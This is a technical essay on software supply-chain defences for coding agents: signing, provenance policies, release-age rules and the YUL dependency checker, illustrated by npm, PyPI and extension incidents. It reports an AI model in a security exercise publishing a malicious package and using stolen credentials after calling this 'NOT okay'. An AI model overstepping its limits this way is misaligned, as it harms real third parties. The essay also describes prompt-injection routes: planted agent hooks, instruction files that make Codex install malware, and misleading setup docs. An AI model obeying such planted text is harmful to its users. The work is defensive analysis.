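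DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that Claude Code, when run on a developer's machine, uses the developer's copy of Git and follows its settings. If those settings tell Git to sign every commit, the agent's commits will normally carry the developer's signature. GitHub can then correctly label a commit "Verified" even though the developer has never seen it. If an attacker hijacks the agent through a bug report, the attacker's code gets the developer's signature too.

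By default, Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits that names the Claude model. GitGuardian relied on this line to count Claude Code's commits, but a developer can turn it off in the settings. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex commits had no such line until early 2026 and looked exactly like human work. A Git commit's signature covers its message, so nobody can later remove the line without invalidating the signature. But whoever makes the commit can leave the line out before signing, and the signature then covers a message that doesn't mention the agent.

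The maintainer of the date package would do better to give the agent its own account and signing key. The history would then show which commits came from the agent even if a line went missing, and the maintainer could revoke the agent's key without replacing their own. This works only if the agent can't use the maintainer's key too. On a shared laptop, the maintainer could keep that key on a hardware device that requires a touch for each signature, though a maintainer who touches it out of habit may still sign the agent's work.

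Signed commits and build provenance are still separate records, and a user who verifies the package sees only the provenance. Version 1.2 of SLSA brings back levels for source code, called the Source Track, which could help connect them. The Source Track provides evidence of how a commit entered the project, including which identities were involved, whether the branch was protected and whether the change met the project's review requirements. A user could require this evidence as well as the build record. For the date package, it could show that the agent wrote the fix and that a different account approved it.

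## What should be checked before an artifact is installed?

A signature protects people only if they or their software check it against what they expect. Suppose a company is about to install version 2.4.1 of the date package, and its tools report a valid signature. An attacker's workflow can also produce a valid signature, so the company has to know in advance which workflow should have signed the release. It can write its expectations as a policy, a list of conditions that a release must meet before anyone runs it.

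### A policy for one package

For the date package, the policy might look like this:

| Check | Required value | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The one in the signed record and, for a version installed before, the one saved at the time | Somebody replaced the file |
| Repository | maintainer/date-package, number 58210347 | A lookalike project, or a name that has changed hands |
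| Workflow | release.yml | Some other script published the package |
| Ref | main | The code came from a branch that nobody reviewed |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | Somebody built the package elsewhere |
| Minimum age | 7 days since publication | Nobody has had time to examine it |

A release has to meet every condition, and a missing signed record should count as a failure. Otherwise an attacker with only a stolen npm login, like the one who published the malicious axios versions, could avoid most of the checks by publishing without a record.

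The company can take most of the required values from earlier releases and ask a person to review a release only when one of them changes. This produces some false alarms, such as when the maintainer renames the main branch. If the first release the company saw was malicious, the policy will also keep enforcing the attacker's values.

An installer can't apply most of this policy unless the company specifies which repository and branch it expects. npm also has no waiting period by default. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, note that an npm install command without a version number fetches the latest release. For container images, the equivalent of checking a saved digest is to request the image by its digest rather than by a tag, because the image's owner can move a tag to a different image. Sharma and colleagues list this among the practices that still have to be built into coding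 agents.

Add-on tools such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain wrap the installer and block packages listed in a malware database. They help once somebody has reported a package, but they don't check whether it came from the right branch.

A team that turns on extra checks should test them on a package that ought to fail. An old installer may ignore the checks without warning, as pnpm did before the Nx Console attack.

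### The Red Hat packages

On 1 June 2026, someone using a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub account published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages. BoostSecurity reconstructed the attack while it was still under way and describes its findings as early and not fully validated.

The main branch accepted changes only through reviewed pull requests. The attacker avoided this protection by creating temporary branches in three repositories and adding a release workflow to each, with the same filename as the real one. This passed npm's check, which covers the workflow's filename but not its branch. Each package contained a script that ran on every npm install. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not tied publishing to a protected release environment, but it could not see the npm settings.

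The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds, so nobody had a realistic chance to review them. But they left a permanent trace in Sigstore's public log. The entry for version 3.6.1 of a Red Hat package called types records the repository, the workflow, the commit and a branch called oidc-61fff775. That entry remains even though npm has removed the version.

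The policy would have rejected this release because the ref wasn't main. A company that checked only for valid provenance from Red Hat's repository, which BoostSecurity describes as the typical check, would have accepted it. But the ref check depends on the rules protecting the branch. In the dforge-mcp attack, the intruder could push to main, so the malicious release would have passed.

### Hooks planted in other branches

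Later the same day, the attacker began adding files to branches that Red Hat's developers were using for ordinary work. The commit messages looked routine and included a marker that stops GitHub from starting CI workflows, so any scan in them would not have run.

By the last wave, about nine and a half hours after the first release, the attacker was planting a disguised program along with two ways to start it automatically. One was a hook in Claude Code's settings file, which made the agent's software run a command at the start of a session. The other was a task for the editor VS Code that ran when a developer opened the folder. According to BoostSecurity, a developer who checked out one of these branches and opened it in either tool would have run the program.

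The installation policy doesn't cover this attack, because the developer installs no package and there is no provenance to check. Removing the malicious packages from npm didn't remove the planted files. The program unpacked itself without using the network, so network limits would not have stopped it from starting.

BoostSecurity advises developers to inspect agent settings and editor tasks before opening an untrusted branch. They can do this on the code host's website, where reading a file doesn't run it. An agent that switches branches on its own needs the same check, which a separate program could do by comparing these files with approved copies before a session starts.

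### When every identity check passes

The TanStack releases of 11 May, which came from the project's real workflow after an attacker had poisoned its cache, would have been much harder for the policy to catch:

| Check | Red Hat | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Pass | Pass |
| Repository | Pass | Pass |
| Workflow | Pass | Pass |
| Ref | Fail | Pass |
| Builder | Pass | Pass |
| Minimum age | Fail | Fail |

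Only the release-age rule would have stopped the TanStack packages. The rule gives others time to find a malicious release but does not detect one itself. A one-day wait would have blocked the malicious axios versions and the unwanted Cline release. BoostSecurity found that npm had removed the Red Hat versions by about 21:55 UTC, 11 hours after the first one appeared. A seven-day wait is much longer than needed for attacks like these.

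These examples probably make the age rule look better than it is. People find attacks on popular packages quickly, but a less conspicuous malicious package can go unreported for weeks, and the rule will then let it through.

The rule also depends on someone checking new releases while everyone else waits. Behavioural scanning can do this, so that detection doesn't depend on the first users getting infected. A scanner runs a package in isolation, or analyses its code, and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as reading stored passwords or contacting an unfamiliar server. Because it examines what the code does, it could catch a malicious release with perfect provenance.

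### A package with no legitimate publisher

Secret scanning, narrow tokens and signing all rely on a legitimate publisher having something to protect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious release with no such publisher. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise and was told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet.

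In the exercise's files, the model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which named a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's systems to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it failed several times to get a phone number before finding an email provider it could use.

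The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems, including automated malware scanners, downloaded and ran it. One scanner belonged to a security company and held some of the company's credentials. The package sent them to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. That explanation is reasonable, but the model's reasoning makes it less reassuring. Early in the run, the model noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic says the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour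 regardless of what it believed.

Controls on a publisher could not have prevented this release. The model opened its own account, so secret scanning had no leaked publishing credential to find. A narrower publishing token would still have allowed it to publish its own package. The model could also have signed the package under its own identity, and the signature would have been valid. The package had no earlier release, so users had no expected repository or workflow to compare it with.

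Least privilege for the agent would have worked, because an agent can't publish to PyPI if it can't reach it. Organisations can also register the package names that their instructions mention before someone else does.

Refusing unapproved packages or waiting a day before installing new ones could have protected the 15 systems. A malware scanner has to examine new packages without waiting, so it should run them on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

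### Agents that choose packages

The fictional setup instructions gave attackers an opening by naming a package that didn't exist, and a coding agent can do the same by inventing a name. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and wait for someone to install it. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Spracklen and others generated 576,000 code samples with 16 language models. At least 5.2% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The rate may be quite different for current agents, which can look a package up before installing it.

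Checking that a package name exists on PyPI only helps until an attacker registers that name. Mythos's package would have passed this check during the hour it was online. A stricter check would also cover how old the package is and whether anyone in the company has approved it.

Attackers can also use setup instructions to mislead an agent. Sharma and colleagues describe work by Bagmar and Saraf, who edited projects' setup documentation to direct agents to misspelled package names, untrusted registries or versions with known flaws. Their defence checks each pip install command before it runs, and it caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios.

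In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described a similar attack on a customer's computer. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the company found an agent instruction file in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines. Its instructions were to change Codex's settings and install a malicious npm package. Forever says its product blocked the installation. When its researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there with Codex.

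An agent may also have helped add a malicious package, @validate-sdk/v2, to a cryptocurrency trading program in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* cites ReversingLabs research that found the commit named Claude Opus as co-author. The credit doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the package. ReversingLabs calls the campaign PromptMink, attributes it to a North Korean group, and says attackers increasingly design packages to appeal to coding assistants.

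PromptMink hid its malware in the dependencies of useful-looking packages. An agent or developer who examined only the useful-looking packages might have found nothing wrong, so the installation policy has to cover every indirect dependency as well. Even then, provenance would be little help, because the attackers were the publishers and could have produced genuine records of their own builds.

An age rule might not have helped either. ReversingLabs tracked more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months, and the attackers kept replacing the malicious parts. Once a project has saved the digest of such a package, the digest check ensures that everyone gets the same malicious file. The best time to stop the package is when the agent first proposes the dependency, so a person should review each new package name even if routine version updates go through automatically.

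### A tampered agent

The software that runs an agent is also an artifact that people install. On 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor served a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from its marketplace for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, Anthropic did not develop the malicious version, and the incident affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor later added a second version to the warning.

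The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the machine and reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. On most Windows and Mac computers, the remote login would have failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. Uninstalling the extension left the attacker's login key in place, so affected users also had to clean the machine and replace any credentials on it.

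Early reports disagreed about where the extension came from. Help Net Security placed it on Open VSX, while an executive at Phorion, the security company that found it, said it came from Anthropic's account on Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's fuller report contradicts both. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates that report to 13 November. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker put the copies directly on the cache that serves its marketplace. Anthropic's release and Open VSX were unaffected.

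The copies carried Anthropic's real extension ID, so checking the name would not have exposed them. Checking the download against a digest or signature from Anthropic would have exposed them, if the editor had done so. Kalu and Davis consider signing most valuable in cases like this, where another company's server stands between the publisher and the user. An age rule would have been less reliable, because someone who can write to a cache may be able to replace the file for an older version, which would then look old enough to install. Many users probably never decided whether to install the update, since Cursor updates extensions automatically by default.

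The attack began when Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for Cursor, exposed an access key Cursor had given it for some shared storage. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* explains that the storage held old records of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials in plain text. These credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but they got the attacker into Cursor's internal tools. Cursor noticed the intrusion and replaced the exposed credentials, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, but by then the attacker also had a credential that could publish extensions.

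### Checking what an agent writes

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks an agent's choice of package before the package reaches the project. Its main purpose is to stop agents from using outdated versions that they remember from training. It works as follows:

1. The agent tries to write a dependency into the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages it needs, or to run a command that adds one.
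2. YUL intercepts the attempt and looks up each package in its registry.
3. If a package doesn't exist, or if the requested version excludes the latest release, YUL blocks the attempt and tells the agent what to change.
4. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.

Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 programming tasks across six package systems, running each task three times with each agent. The tasks asked for a feature without mentioning any package. Without YUL, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, runs that began with an outdated choice ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 cases for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek.

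Much of the problem came from GitHub Actions, the components that make up GitHub workflows, where both agents chose an outdated version in all 30 of their runs. Without those runs, the rate falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent ever chose an outdated npm or PyPI package, mainly because their installation commands look up the latest version. YUL would therefore probably have made little difference to the date package's npm dependencies.

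In GitHub Actions, YUL also made the agents refer to components by a fixed commit. Without it, they usually used a movable tag, as OpenAI's signing workflow had done.

Some of the failures occurred because the agent distrusted YUL's advice. YUL recommended versions newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs the model suspected a prompt injection. It sometimes checked the advice and then accepted it, but in two runs it refused. Opus never voiced this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code, which tells the model to treat hook messages as coming from the user. That makes a defensive hook more effective, but it may also give a planted hook, like those in the Red Hat branches, more influence over the model.

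YUL missed two outdated versions because they were in an unusual part of the manifest, so Sharma and colleagues' claim that it "guarantees" agents never use outdated dependencies is too strong. Still, YUL can block a change that the model has agreed to make. When Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, it complied, and YUL blocked the change.

### The latest version or an older one?

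YUL and a release-age rule give an agent conflicting instructions. On the day of the TanStack attack, the latest versions were malicious, so YUL would have rejected the older, safe versions and directed the agent to install the malicious ones. Sharma and colleagues don't consider this possibility.

Even with no attack under way, an agent may be unable to satisfy both rules. If a package has a new release every T days and the minimum age is A days, the latest release is old enough for only this share of the time:

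(T − A) / T, or zero if T is less than A

With monthly releases, the agent can satisfy both YUL and a seven-day age rule on 23 days out of 30, or 77% of the time. During the other seven days, YUL rejects the older version and the age rule rejects the newer one. With weekly or more frequent releases, the agent can practically never satisfy both.

Sharma and colleagues prefer the latest version because it fixes known flaws, and they object that waiting periods leave projects exposed for longer. They cite a 2015 study which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. Some of that difference may be due to general neglect of those projects. They also cite a Datadog report that the median dependency in production is 278 days behind its latest major version. A seven-day wait adds little to that delay.

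A sensible compromise is to choose the newest release that is at least seven days old. A tool like YUL could look up that version instead of the latest one, so the agent would get a single instruction it can follow.

Urgent security fixes need an exception, because attackers may start exploiting a flaw as soon as it becomes public. The exception is safer if it requires a warning from a source other than the package's publisher and a person's approval of that one version. It shouldn't rely on the release notes, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.
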